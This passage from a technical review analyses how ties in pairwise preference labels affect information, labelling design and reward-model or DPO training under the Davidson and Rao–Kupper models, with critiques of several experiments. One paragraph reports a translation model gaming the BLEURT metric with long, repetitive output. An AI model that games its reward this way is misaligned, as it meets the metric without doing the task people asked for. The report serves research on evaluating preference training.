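If every pair meets equally often, splitting ties ranks the items by their points, as Davidson's model does. Dropping ties can unbalance such a design. With θ = 3, it removes half the comparisons between equal items but only 11% of those at a gap of 3. Mismatches are then overrepresented in the remaining data, and the fitted scores depend more on results against much weaker or stronger opponents than on results against close rivals.

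## How much information does a tie carry, and how many labels does it save?

Dropping ties distorts the scores and discards labels that a developer has paid for. The share of the data's information lost this way varies from pair to pair. It can be zero when the two items are equal and more than half when one item is much stronger than the other.

### Keeping ties or dropping them

Suppose that ties follow Davidson's model and that we know ν. Count a win for item i as ½, a tie as 0 and a loss as −½. The slope of the log-likelihood in d is then the value of the reply minus its expected value, δ/2, where δ is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. The variance of this slope is the Fisher information about d. Writing D for the decisive share, meaning the probability that the labeller picks either item, we get

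I_keep = (D − δ²)/4.

If an analyst drops the ties, a share D of the comparisons remains, and each carries the Bradley–Terry information σ(d)σ(−d). In terms of D and δ, the product of the two is

I_drop = (D − δ²/D)/4.

When two items are equal, δ is zero and the two quantities agree. Otherwise I_drop is smaller, because D is below 1. The table uses ν = 2, the value implicit in Elo ratings.

| Score gap d | Tie rate | Information, ties kept | Information, ties dropped | Share that dropping keeps | Labels needed after dropping |
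|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 100% | 1.00 times as many |
| 1 | 47% | 0.118 | 0.104 | 89% | 1.13 times |
| 2 | 39% | 0.098 | 0.064 | 65% | 1.54 times |
| 3 | 30% | 0.075 | 0.032 | 43% | 2.35 times |

The number of discarded labels is a poor guide to how much information is lost. At d = 0, dropping ties discards half the labels but no information about the gap, while at d = 3 it discards 30% of the labels and 57% of the information. If a dataset had equally many pairs at each of the four gaps, and all of them bore equally on the parameters of a reward model, dropping ties would keep 78% of the information, and the developer would need about 28% more labels to make up the loss. Less information is lost when ties are rarer. With ν = 1, dropping them keeps 92%, 75% and 56% of the information at gaps of 1, 2 and 3.

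A tie between equal items has a slope of zero, so it leaves the estimated gap unchanged, but an unexpected tie changes it a lot. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) gives the Elo-type update for Davidson's model, where K is the change in rating for each point above expectation. With ν = 2 and a gap of 3, the favourite's expected score is 0.82 points, so a win raises its rating by 0.18K and a tie lowers it by 0.32K. Ties make up 30% of the results at this gap but contribute 40% of the information. Dropping them loses more than that 40%, because it also makes the wins less surprising by raising the favourite's chance of winning from 67% to 95%.

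An analyst can keep this information without fitting Davidson's model. Firth and colleagues note that an item's wins plus half its ties are a sufficient statistic for its strength. For a single pair, counting each tie as half a win for each item therefore preserves all the information the replies contain about d, as long as the analyst converts the result to the right scale.

Splitting ties into half-wins makes the standard errors too large, because the two-outcome formula treats a half-win as if it were as noisy as a coin toss, although its value is always exactly ½. In the Viennese students' choices of university, 10.9% of replies were ties, enough to inflate the standard errors by about 6% for evenly matched universities. When Cattelan replaced split ties with a threshold model, the standard errors fell by 4–7%, equivalent to an apparent saving of 9–13% in labels. Both analyses used every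 tie, and most of the apparent saving probably comes from correcting the inflated standard errors.

If ties come from a threshold, as in the Rao–Kupper model, dropping them loses more information than it does under Davidson's model. A tie has a slope of −δ in the Rao–Kupper model, twice as steep as in Davidson's for the same δ. With θ = 3, dropping ties keeps 100%, 65%, 30% and 18% of the information at gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3, even if the analyst knows θ and corrects the resulting bias. Part of the difference arises because the same gap corresponds to different win ratios in the two models. When one item wins 4.35 times as often as the other, dropping ties keeps 65% of the information under Rao–Kupper and 78% under Davidson.

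All these figures assume that we know ν, the parameter that sets how common ties are. If we had to estimate ν from the same pair, the information about d would fall to exactly I_drop, because the ties would serve only to estimate ν. This is another form of H. A. David's objection to Davidson's model. In a large dataset with one ν, we can estimate it from the other pairs, and almost no information about d is lost. If ν differs between labellers or kinds of prompt, some of the saving disappears.

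### What an unsure learner gains from a tie

Fisher information describes small adjustments to an estimate that is already near the truth. A learner who knows little about a pair gains from a tie even when its best guess is that the items are equal. Suppose the learner considers gaps of −3, 0 and 3 equally likely. With ν = 2, the probability of a tie is 30%, 50% and 30%, respectively. Using one tie instead of dropping it raises the probability that the items are equal from 33% to 46% and reduces the variance of the gap from 6 to 4.9.

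*Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (Szczecinski and Tihon, 2021) builds rating algorithms on this idea. They give each player's skill a mean and a variance, approximate the distribution as normal, and update it after each game. In Davidson's model, the log-likelihood has the same curvature at a given gap whatever the reply, and in this approximation the curvature determines how much the variance shrinks. If the gap has mean 0 and variance 4, and ν = 2, a tie leaves the mean at 0 but reduces the variance to 1/(¼ + ⅛), or about 2.7, so the learner becomes more confident in the same estimate.

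Near-equal pairs are still the best ones to query when ties are kept, because I_keep is largest at d = 0. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses the same intuition to select queries.

### Should labellers have a tie option?

The discussion so far has covered what to do with ties when labellers have a tie button. A developer designing the labelling screen also has to decide whether to offer the button, and that depends on what labellers would do without it.

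Start with two equal items in the Rao–Kupper model. Each wins with probability 1/(1 + θ), a win has a slope of θ/(1 + θ) in absolute value, and a tie has a slope of zero. A three-way reply therefore carries

I = 2 × 1/(1 + θ) × [θ/(1 + θ)]² = 2θ²/(1 + θ)³.

If labellers who must choose go by the sign of the same faint perceived difference, the forced choice is a Bradley–Terry comparison and its information is 0.25. Knowing the perceived difference itself would give 1/3, the most any set of reply options can provide.

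The three-way reply carries the most information at θ = 2, when a third of equal pairs tie. Its information is then 0.296, which is 18.5% more than the forced choice provides. The tie option helps because the weakest perceived differences are recorded as ties instead of wins, so each remaining win is better evidence. As θ rises further, too few wins remain. Above θ = 4.24, when about 62% of equal pairs tie, the three-way reply carries less information than the forced choice.

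The gain is larger for unequal items. The next table uses θ = 3 and assumes that the analyst knows this.

| Score gap d | Three replies | Forced, same perception | Forced, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.197 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.113 | 0.045 | 0.061 |

At a gap of 2, allowing ties doubles the information per reply. A forced choice between such items nearly always goes the same way, but the mix of wins and ties still varies with the size of the gap.

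If labellers who see no difference are forced to choose and toss a coin, comparisons between equal items lose a share of their information equal to the tie rate, which is half at θ = 3. This happens because the coin toss makes "no visible difference" look like a real preference. When the gap between items is large, tossing a coin is slightly more informative than following the faint perception, because it produces more upsets, and their frequency helps to estimate the gap.

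Davidson's model leads to the opposite advice for close pairs. Its choice axiom implies that labellers without a tie button would choose with the Bradley–Terry odds. Between equal items, a forced choice carries Fisher information of 0.25 about the gap and a three-way reply carries D/4, where D is the probability of a decisive reply. Offering the button therefore loses a share of the information equal to the tie rate. With ν = 2, the tie option gives more information than a forced choice once the gap exceeds about 2.1, and 65% more at a gap of 3.

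Peirce and Jastrow's experiments with weights favoured the same-perception rule over both alternatives, and two later sources also support it. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* uses 19 data sets with significant response biases to compare a model in which undecided observers guess with one in which perception always determines the choice. On a criterion that penalises extra parameters, the perception model fitted better in 18 of the data sets, and in all 19 when compared with a simpler form of the guessing model.

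In *Corroborating the 2-AFC and 2-AC Thurstonian models using both a model system* (2004), tasters compared salt solutions of different strengths. The difference they could taste averaged 1.66 standard deviations when they had to choose and 1.54 when they could answer "no difference". If tasters who noticed no difference had chosen at random when forced to choose, the forced-choice figure would have been the smaller one.

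If this carries over to chatbot answers, a tie option helps modestly with close pairs and greatly with unequal pairs, as long as labellers do not overuse it. Neither the perception rule nor the coin toss accounts for labellers who go by length or style when forced to choose.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana use simulations to make a stronger case for three replies, but their settings favour that format. They drew the two edges of the zone of indecision from ranges that leave observers undecided about identical stimuli in 84% to 99.5% of trials. Forced choice was bound to lose a lot of information, because observers could resolve all those undecided trials only by guessing. Aggregating the replies into "same" and "different" gave results between those of the other two formats, since it hides which stimulus the observer chose but adds no guesses.

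An experimenter can do this calculation before collecting any data. *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* (Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff, 2012) explains how to obtain standard errors and exact statistical power for the version with normal errors. Some designers force a choice for a different reason, to make respondents set priorities instead of rating everything equally. *Wiki surveys* (2012) describes this as an advantage of online polls that ask people to choose between two ideas at a time.

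### Why finer labels help in theory

Liu and colleagues, whose ordinal method trains on a tie as a label of ½, prove that such labels are never worse than forced ones by a standard measure of how easily a model overfits. Let Z be the label for a pair, on any scale from 0 to 1. Their only assumption about the labellers is

E[Z | x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 is better than y_2 | x),

where the right side is the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If 80% prefer it, for example, labels of 1 in 60% of cases and ½ in 40% satisfy the condition. Liu and colleagues show that suitable labels exist for every scale that runs from 0 to 1 and every true share. They call the assumption "wisdom of the crowd", after the 787 visitors to an English fair whose guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, when the true weight was 1,198.

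The usual loss is linear in the label Z, so two labelling scales with the same average label have the same expected loss. Finer labels therefore help only when data is limited, because they are less noisy. Two-way labels amount to three-way labels with every tie replaced by a fair coin toss, which adds noise but keeps the average the same.

The theorem measures the effect of this noise by Rademacher complexity,

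R = (1/n) E[ max_h Σ_i ε_i ℓ(Z_i, h(x_i)) ],

where n is the number of pairs, ℓ is the loss, h ranges over the reward models that training could produce, x_i stands for the prompt and both answers, and each ε_i is +1 or −1 at random. A high R means that some model in the class can match random signs, which is a warning of overfitting. For any fixed set of signs, the maximum is a convex function of the labels. By Jensen's inequality, adding noise to the labels can then raise its average but never lower it. It follows that

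R(exact shares) ≤ R(labels with ties) ≤ R(two-way labels).

The same ordering holds for DPO and for the hinge loss, which penalises a pair only when the gap is smaller than a set margin. The theorem doesn't give the size of the differences, which may be zero. It also concerns a term in an upper bound on the error, so a smaller R does not guarantee a better reward model.

The variance of a label gives a better idea of how many labels ties save. Let p be the share who prefer the first answer and T the tie rate. A two-way label has variance p(1 − p), and under the unbiasedness assumption a three-way label has variance p(1 − p) − T/4. For two equal answers that tie a third of the time, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.167, so a third fewer labels give the same precision. This matches the coin-toss result, where the loss from forcing a choice equals the tie rate.

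The agreement depends on how labellers make forced choices, and the assumption fails under the other accounts. With θ = 3 and a gap of 1, the average three-way label is 0.68. Forced labellers would choose the better answer 73% of the time if they followed their perception, and 68% only if they tossed coins for ties. Under Davidson's model with ν = 2, the average label is 0.62, again compared with 73% for forced choices. For equal answers, both averages are ½.

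Guessing the ox's weight is therefore a weak analogy. Some visitors guessed too high and others too low, so their errors cancelled. A threshold moves every labeller's average reply towards ½, so adding labellers does not remove the shift.

Liu and colleagues prefer their method to the Rao–Kupper model because theirs has no θ to tune and extends easily to five grades. They also argue that a reward model only needs to capture the overall trend of preferences, not to predict ties. Their first argument is weaker than it looks, since one can estimate thresholds from the data. The overall trend is enough for choosing the better of two answers, but reinforcement learning and DPO also use the size of the reward gap between them, which splitting ties shrinks.

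### Experiments with simulated ties

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues needed the same pairs labelled on several scales. They used a reward model with 27 billion parameters to compute a preference probability for each of about 77,000 pairs in a public dataset. Most of the probabilities were close to 1, and the researchers flattened the distribution so that it peaked between 0.6 and 0.7. From these probabilities they drew labels on scales with two, three or five levels, and trained small Llama and Gemma models on each set of labels. The table gives the models' accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

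| Labels | Llama 1B, held-out | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On RewardBench, adding a tie level raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models, which is most of the gain from exact probabilities. On held-out pairs, the differences were within the variation between runs. With the hinge loss, which was tested only on Llama, the tie level added 0.4 points on RewardBench, also within that variation.

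The experiment's rule for generating ties probably exaggerates their benefit. If the better answer wins a two-way comparison with probability p, the rule draws a tie with probability 2(1 − p) and otherwise a win for the better answer. At p = 0.73, 27% of the two-way labels are wrong, while the three-way labels are 54% ties and 46% correct wins. Allowing ties cuts the label's variance by about two thirds in this case. Two equal answers always tie under this rule, unlike the identical samples in the taste tests that Christensen and colleagues describe. The rule produces the highest tie rate that the unbiasedness assumption allows, so the experiment's result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit of allowing ties than to a forecast for human labellers.

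Their second experiment fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. The loss in the table penalises gaps of the wrong size as well as wrong orderings.

| Share of ties | Llama 1B, loss | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, loss | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 76.6% | 6.48 | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 76.7% | 0.60 | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 75.5% | 0.58 | 82.8% |
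| 75% | 0.53 | 77.5% | 0.61 | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% |

Training on ties alone failed, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score. Between 0% and 75% ties, accuracy on RewardBench showed no consistent trend, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 1.8 points. The loss changed much more. A model that scores all answers equally has a loss of 0.69, but Gemma trained without ties had a loss of 6.48 while ordering most pairs correctly, so the gaps between its scores must have been far too large. The decisive labels appear to come from a rule under which the worse answer never wins, so without ties nothing in the data limited the gaps.

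Ties in this experiment therefore improved the size of the gaps more than the order of the answers. The results also suggest that ties can replace a quarter of the decisive pairs without harm. They do not show how many labels a developer saves by keeping ties, because no run dropped the ties and trained on the remaining pairs.

### Fewer labels or less effort?

More recent studies measure savings from other kinds of extra information about each pair. In simulations where response time reflected the strength of preference, *ResponseRank* needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to match it. On the MultiPref data, where agreement between annotators served as the measure of strength, it needed about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair had four annotations. A developer who would otherwise buy one label per pair would therefore need 2.8 times as many labels to use the method.

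Asking annotators how strong their preference is costs much less than hiring three more of them, but it helped less. When the method used their ratings of "slight" or "clear", the score on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41), compared with 3.0 points when it used agreement among annotators. The method discards ties, although its developers suggest using them as signs of a small difference.

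*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds a label of good, normal or bad to each answer, which distinguishes a pair of good answers from a pair of bad ones. When an AI system assigned the labels and people lightly corrected them, the average score over four benchmarks changed by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size. When people carefully labelled 31,000 role-play examples by hand, the score on a role-play test rose by 1.1 points, or by 2.1 when training also included general data without quality labels. The method requires two extra judgements per pair, and the experiments do not show whether putting the same effort into more comparisons would have helped as much.

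A tie button is useful if it increases the information collected per hour of work. With θ = 2, a three-way reply about equal answers carries 18.5% more information than a forced choice guided by perception, so the button helps unless it increases the time per reply by more than 18.5%. With θ = 6, 71% of equal pairs tie and each reply carries 16% less information, so the button helps only if it cuts the time per reply by more than 16%. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana assume that every format takes the same effort per trial, which their simulations could not test.

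According to *Are you sure?*, forced-choice tests in vision research need about twice as many trials as tests that ask whether the person saw the stimulus, because guesses are right half the time. Many researchers accept the extra trials because answers to the yes-or-no question depend on how cautious each person is.

People tend to respond faster when their preference is strong, so near-equal pairs are probably the slowest to label. A tie button could save the time a labeller would spend searching for a reason to choose. But a tired labeller might also use it to avoid reading closely, and θ would then measure fatigue as well as perception. When the answers are long, labellers do most of the work by reading them, before they choose a reply. The button then saves little time, and a developer who drops the tie has paid almost the full price of a comparison without using it.

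## What happens when the training objective has a tie outcome?

A developer can train with a likelihood that gives ties their own probability instead of splitting them. *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (2018) did this in a system that learns what a user likes by asking about two options at a time. Users could call the options equivalent, because even experts sometimes cannot tell which is better. In 2024, three groups applied the idea to language models. Chen and colleagues built both the Rao–Kupper and the Davidson model into DPO. Liu, Ge and Zhu used only the Rao–Kupper model, as did Guo, Yin and colleagues in *TODO*.

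### The losses and their gradients

DPO's formula for the score gap does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model, so Chen and colleagues could change the likelihood and keep the rest. Both tie models use only the gap between two scores, so the term Z(x), which nobody can compute, still cancels. As before, d is β times the difference between the winner's and the loser's log-probability ratios, and in a tied pair either answer can take the winner's place. With α = log θ, the Rao–Kupper losses are

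win: −log σ(d − α)

tie: −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(θ² − 1),

and the Davidson losses are

win: log(1 + e^(−d) + νe^(−d/2))

tie: log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν) − log ν.

The force that training exerts on d is the negative slope of the loss with respect to d. In the Rao–Kupper model, this force is σ(α − d) for a win and σ(α − d) − σ(α + d) for a tie. In Davidson's model, as in the Elo system, it is the points an answer received minus the points expected. A win is worth 1 point and a tie ½, so the expected points, S, are the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie. The force is therefore 1 − S for a win and ½ − S for a tie. The table uses the settings of Chen and colleagues, θ = 3 and ν = 2.

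| Current gap d | DPO, win | Rao–Kupper, win | Davidson, win | Rao–Kupper, tie | Davidson, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

Training on a win always widens the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's, though more weakly as the gap grows. Training on a tie shrinks the gap, whichever answer is ahead. Ordinary DPO lacks this second effect. If someone marks one of two equal answers as the winner, DPO favors that answer with an initial gradient weight of 0.50, and further training on that pair never narrows the gap.

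Both new losses closely resemble ordinary DPO. In the Rao–Kupper tie loss, log(θ² − 1) is constant when θ is fixed, so it does not affect training. The other two terms are the losses for a win by the first answer and a win by the second. Rao–Kupper training is therefore DPO with a constant margin α, applied to data in which every tied pair appears twice, once with each answer as the winner.

At ν = 2, one Davidson comparison is equivalent to two Bradley–Terry comparisons at half the gap, so the Davidson loss is, apart from a constant, twice the ordinary DPO loss with β halved and each tie split into two half-wins. A developer could run either method with existing DPO code and a few changes to the data. A fair comparison with plain DPO has to allow for the margin in one method and the change of β in the other.

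### Translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues tested their losses on Chinese–English and French–English translation with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. No person had labeled any of the pairs a tie. For translation, they formed the clear pair from the candidates with the highest and lowest BLEURT scores out of 32, and the tied pair from the two different candidates with the closest scores. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 of each for French.

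The summarization dataset recorded human choices but no ties. The team trained an ordinary DPO model on all of it and, for each post, treated the pair with the smallest score gap as a tie. These ties made up 15.3% of the pairs. As a check, the team swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and trained plain DPO again. The model's win rate against human-written summaries rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, so the original labels on these pairs contained little useful information.

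The next table gives each method's best score and, where several runs reached it, the lowest KL divergence among them. KL divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model. A second reward model judged the summaries. The table leaves out one run whose translations were three times too long.

| Training | Chinese, BLEURT | KL | French, BLEURT | KL | Summaries, win rate | KL |
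|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 76.5 | 10.7 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, with tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 76.4 | 8.5 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| Rao–Kupper, with tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 76.6 | 13.3 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson, with tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 76.6 | 10.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

On Chinese, training on tied pairs marked as wins lowered plain DPO's score, and the tie-aware losses restored it at less than half the divergence. On French, the four methods are hard to tell apart. On summaries, both tie-aware losses did well at low divergence. At a divergence of 10 to 13, they won 67% to 68% of comparisons, against 64% for DPO on clear pairs. With only 256 test summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points.

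Chen and colleagues attribute the lower divergence to regularization. Two equal answers have a true gap of zero, so a model that has learned the tie correctly keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities. In the translation data, half of all pairs were ties, which kept the model close to the reference model in this way.

A larger β also keeps the model closer to the reference, so perhaps changing β could have done everything that ties did. On Chinese, raising β from 0.5 to 1.55 in plain DPO cut the divergence from 51.0 to 29.0 and raised the score from 66.5 to 67.1. The team tested no larger β, although the score had not begun to fall.

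The Davidson identity allows a sharper comparison because, without ties, the Davidson loss at ν = 2 is twice the DPO loss at half the β. Chen and colleagues had run DPO on clear pairs at several suitable values of β. The factor of two should hardly matter, because their optimizer rescales the gradients.

| Davidson's β (DPO's β) | Score with ties | KL with ties | Score without ties | KL without ties |
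|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (0.2) | 67.1 | 17.0 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| 0.8 (0.4) | 67.1 | 13.3 | 66.4 | 56.0 |
| 1.0 (0.5) | 67.0 | 10.1 | 66.5 | 51.0 |

In these Chinese–English runs, the tied pairs themselves cut the divergence by a factor of four or five and raised the score by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Neither a margin nor a change of β can explain that. But by the same identity, splitting the ties in plain DPO would have given the same result. The experiment is therefore good evidence against marking ties as wins, but it doesn't show that a tie needs an outcome of its own. In the matching runs for summaries, adding ties had no consistent effect. The win rate changed by −3.1, +1.2 and +3.5 points, and the divergence fell twice and rose once.

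In the French runs, one model trained with ties exploited a flaw in BLEURT, which fails to penalize long, repetitive translations. Chen and colleagues count a model as exploiting this flaw if its translations are more than 1.5 times as long as they should be and it scores below the starting model on COMET, another automatic measure. They link the problem to high divergence and recommend ties as one remedy. But the Rao–Kupper model with β = 1.2 met both criteria at a divergence of only 11.8, with a length ratio of 1.57 and a COMET score of 84.8, compared with 85.4 for the starting model. Plain DPO on clear pairs, with the same β and the same divergence, had a length ratio of 0.98 and a COMET score of 86.5.

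### Can the trained model recognize a tie?

A model trained this way also gives a probability for each of the three outcomes, so it can classify a new pair by picking the most likely one. With θ = 3, a tie is the most likely outcome when the absolute gap is below 0.85. With Davidson's ν = 2, the limit is 1.39. Chen and colleagues tested both rules on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs from a Chinese–English test set not used in training. These are the accuracies at β = 0.1.

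| Rule and training | Overall | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper rule: DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Rao–Kupper rule: DPO, with tied pairs | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao–Kupper rule: Rao–Kupper loss | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Davidson rule: DPO, clear pairs only | 65.3% | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| Davidson rule: DPO, with tied pairs | 71.0% | 59.1% | 82.8% |
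| Davidson rule: Davidson loss | 73.8% | 79.6% | 67.9% |

More than half of the improvement under each rule came from adding tied pairs to plain DPO, with one answer in each pair marked as the winner. Even nearly arbitrary labels contain some information about closeness, because similar pairs push the model in opposite directions. The new losses added another 6 and 3 points. Overall accuracy fell in every row as β rose, and at β = 1 the two new losses reached only 58.5% and 62.7%.

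No band for ties, however wide, could separate tied pairs from clear ones well under plain DPO, because its gaps had a standard deviation of 13.2 for tied pairs and 12.0 for clear pairs. A gap of 13 implies near-certainty about the winner, so DPO trained only on clear pairs had formed confident preferences between translations that BLEURT scored as nearly equal. The Rao–Kupper loss reduced the standard deviation for tied pairs to 1.3 while keeping a mean gap of 2.9 for clear pairs.

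### Correcting labels that people were forced to give

Liu, Ge and Zhu also tried to repair existing data, in which labellers had no tie option. They proved that forced choices shrink the learned gaps if undecided labellers toss a coin. At each training step, they use the formula to compute the shrinkage implied by the model's current gap, and subtract this error from the gap inside the DPO loss. They tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 human choices.

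| θ assumed in the correction | 1 (plain DPO) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, 160-million-parameter model | 53.3% | 55.8% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

The seven-point improvement is large, but the theory does not predict it. Shrinkage changes the size of a gap but not its sign, so correcting it should not change accuracy once the model has enough data. The test set also appears to have been small. All four accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests 240 pairs and a standard error of about three points for each accuracy.

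The correction may even work backwards. Subtracting the error enlarges the gap inside the loss. Training then fits this enlarged gap to the labels, so the model's own gap ends up smaller than before. With θ = 5, a true gap of 1 would come out as 0.58 in plain DPO and as 0.33 with the correction. One could recover the true gap by applying the shrinkage inside the loss, or by training normally and enlarging the gaps afterwards. For small gaps, the method as described acts like DPO with β raised from 0.1 to 0.18, so its benefit may be another effect of regularization.

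The team also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with θ = 5, the best value in the first test. It beat plain DPO in 55.8% of comparisons judged by Llama 3 70B and in 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2 72B. Both judges could declare a tie by answering "neither" or "both", but the win rates exclude ties.

### Ties labelled by other models

In their last experiment, Liu, Ge and Zhu labeled ties in the Anthropic data by asking the same two models whether the two responses in each pair were equally good. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labeled 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2% of the total. People choose ties far more often; Guo and colleagues found that 29.4% of the votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset were ties.

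The full dataset contained so few ties that they would hardly affect training, so the researchers built smaller datasets with different shares of ties. They compared a model trained with the Rao–Kupper loss with one trained by plain DPO on the original human choices. The tie-aware model's win rate rose with the share of ties and was clearly above 50% when the data contained only ties. With Llama as labeller and Qwen as judge, it stayed above 50% whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. The results were somewhat weaker with the roles reversed, which the researchers attributed to Qwen labelling too many pairs as equal.

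They conclude that tied samples improve the reward model, but the result for ties alone has a simpler explanation. DPO starts from the reference model, where every gap is zero. The gradient from a tie is also zero there, so training on ties alone changes nothing. The untrained starting model therefore beat the same model after DPO on human choices between answers that another model considered equal. This shows that training on forced choices between near-equal answers can make a model worse, but not that the winning model learned anything from ties.

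### How much of the gain needs ties?

Guo and colleagues used larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Most of their training data came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored each response. They counted two responses with equal scores as tied, which was the case for 17.0% of the pairs. They built training sets of 20,000 pairs with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% ties, so each added tie replaced a decisive pair.

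Their method, TODO, did better than DPO in most tests, including those where the training data had no ties. On six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, Mistral averaged 69.3% before preference training, 66.2% after DPO on data without ties, and 71.0% after TODO on the same data. Replacing 20% of the pairs with ties raised TODO's average only to 71.2%. Without ties, TODO is DPO with a constant margin, so nearly all of its advantage over tie-free DPO came from the margin. For Llama 3 the differences were small throughout, and TODO's best average, 71.1%, was the same as the starting model's.

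Comparing models at a fixed margin better isolates the effect of the ties. Guo and colleagues did this with Mistral on two datasets, UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena votes. The Chatbot Arena ties are the only ones in the three 2024 studies that came from people. The table gives accuracy on decisive test pairs.

| Training data | DPO | TODO, α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
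| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% | 77.7% | 77.3% | diverged |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 76.4% |

Ties from GPT-4's scores lowered TODO's accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Ties from people raised it by 1.7 points at the smallest margin, but the gain shrank as α grew and became a loss at 0.8. The contrast may arise because equal GPT-4 scores are a poor sign that people would find two answers equal. It could also be due to chance, since an accuracy near 77% on 1,500 test pairs, the size of the UltraFeedback test set, has a standard error of 1.1 points. The result with human ties is still the most encouraging one here. Chen and colleagues and Liu, Ge and Zhu had both named the lack of human tie data as a limitation of their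 work.

None of the three groups estimated the threshold from how often ties occurred. Guo and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their main experiments, but got their best result on Arena votes with α = 0.1, at which even two equal answers would tie only 5% of the time. Ties made up more than three times that share of the data. A tie can be the most likely outcome only if θ is above 2 (α above 0.69), so at these settings the trained model would never classify a pair as tied. Used this way, the threshold is a training setting, like a learning rate, and no longer describes the labellers.

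With a larger threshold, α = 1.2, training diverged in three of the four settings, all except UltraFeedback with ties. Ties also prevented divergence on UltraFeedback at α = 0.8, which is consistent with their pull towards zero steadying the training. Chen and colleagues trained with α = 1.10 and reported no divergence, so the largest stable threshold probably depends on other settings too.

Later work on margins gives further reason to doubt that ties explain every gain. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models for role-playing chatbots with no tie outcome and a margin that varies between pairs. The reward model can also predict text, and the margin is wider when the model already assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. On general-purpose data, this method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 87.4 to 90.5, whereas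 margins in *Llama 2* had added at most half a point. The *ChARM* method also trains the model to keep predicting text, which may account for part of the improvement.

### Reward models for video

The Rao–Kupper loss has since spread to video generation. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) adopted it in *Reward Lightning* for a reward model at Tencent, citing a 2025 paper on improving video generation with human feedback. They set θ to 5, which implies that two equally good videos tie two thirds of the time.

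Their ties were computed from ratings of individual videos. Five professionals rated each video from 1 to 3 for motion, fit to the prompt and visual quality, with the first two counting double. A pair is a tie if the weighted totals differ by at most 1, so a one-grade difference in visual quality alone produces a tie, but the same difference in motion alone produces a winner. About a quarter of the 64,390 pairs could not tie because the team decided their winners by rule, ranking real videos above generated ones and videos made in many steps above those made in a few.

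On VideoGen-RewardBench, the model's accuracy was 86.6% on decisive pairs and 72.2% with ties included. VideoAlign, the best earlier model that works on finished video frames, scored 73.6% and 61.3%. The tie outcome may not have contributed to the improvement, because Cheng and colleagues also changed the architecture and the data, and did not compare their loss with plain Bradley–Terry. The tie term appears only in the paper's appendix, and the training objective in the body omits it.

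The loss did have a weakness. On easy pairs, such as a real video against a generated one, nothing stops the gap from growing, and the model learned to recognize superficial signs of generated video, which made it worse at detecting finer differences. Ties cannot prevent this directly, because they only narrow the gap on pairs that tie. The team therefore tracked the average gap on difficult pairs and stopped rewarding any increase beyond it on easy ones. Without this cap, accuracy with ties included was ten points lower, at 62.2%.

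## Does a tie mean that the two answers are equally good?

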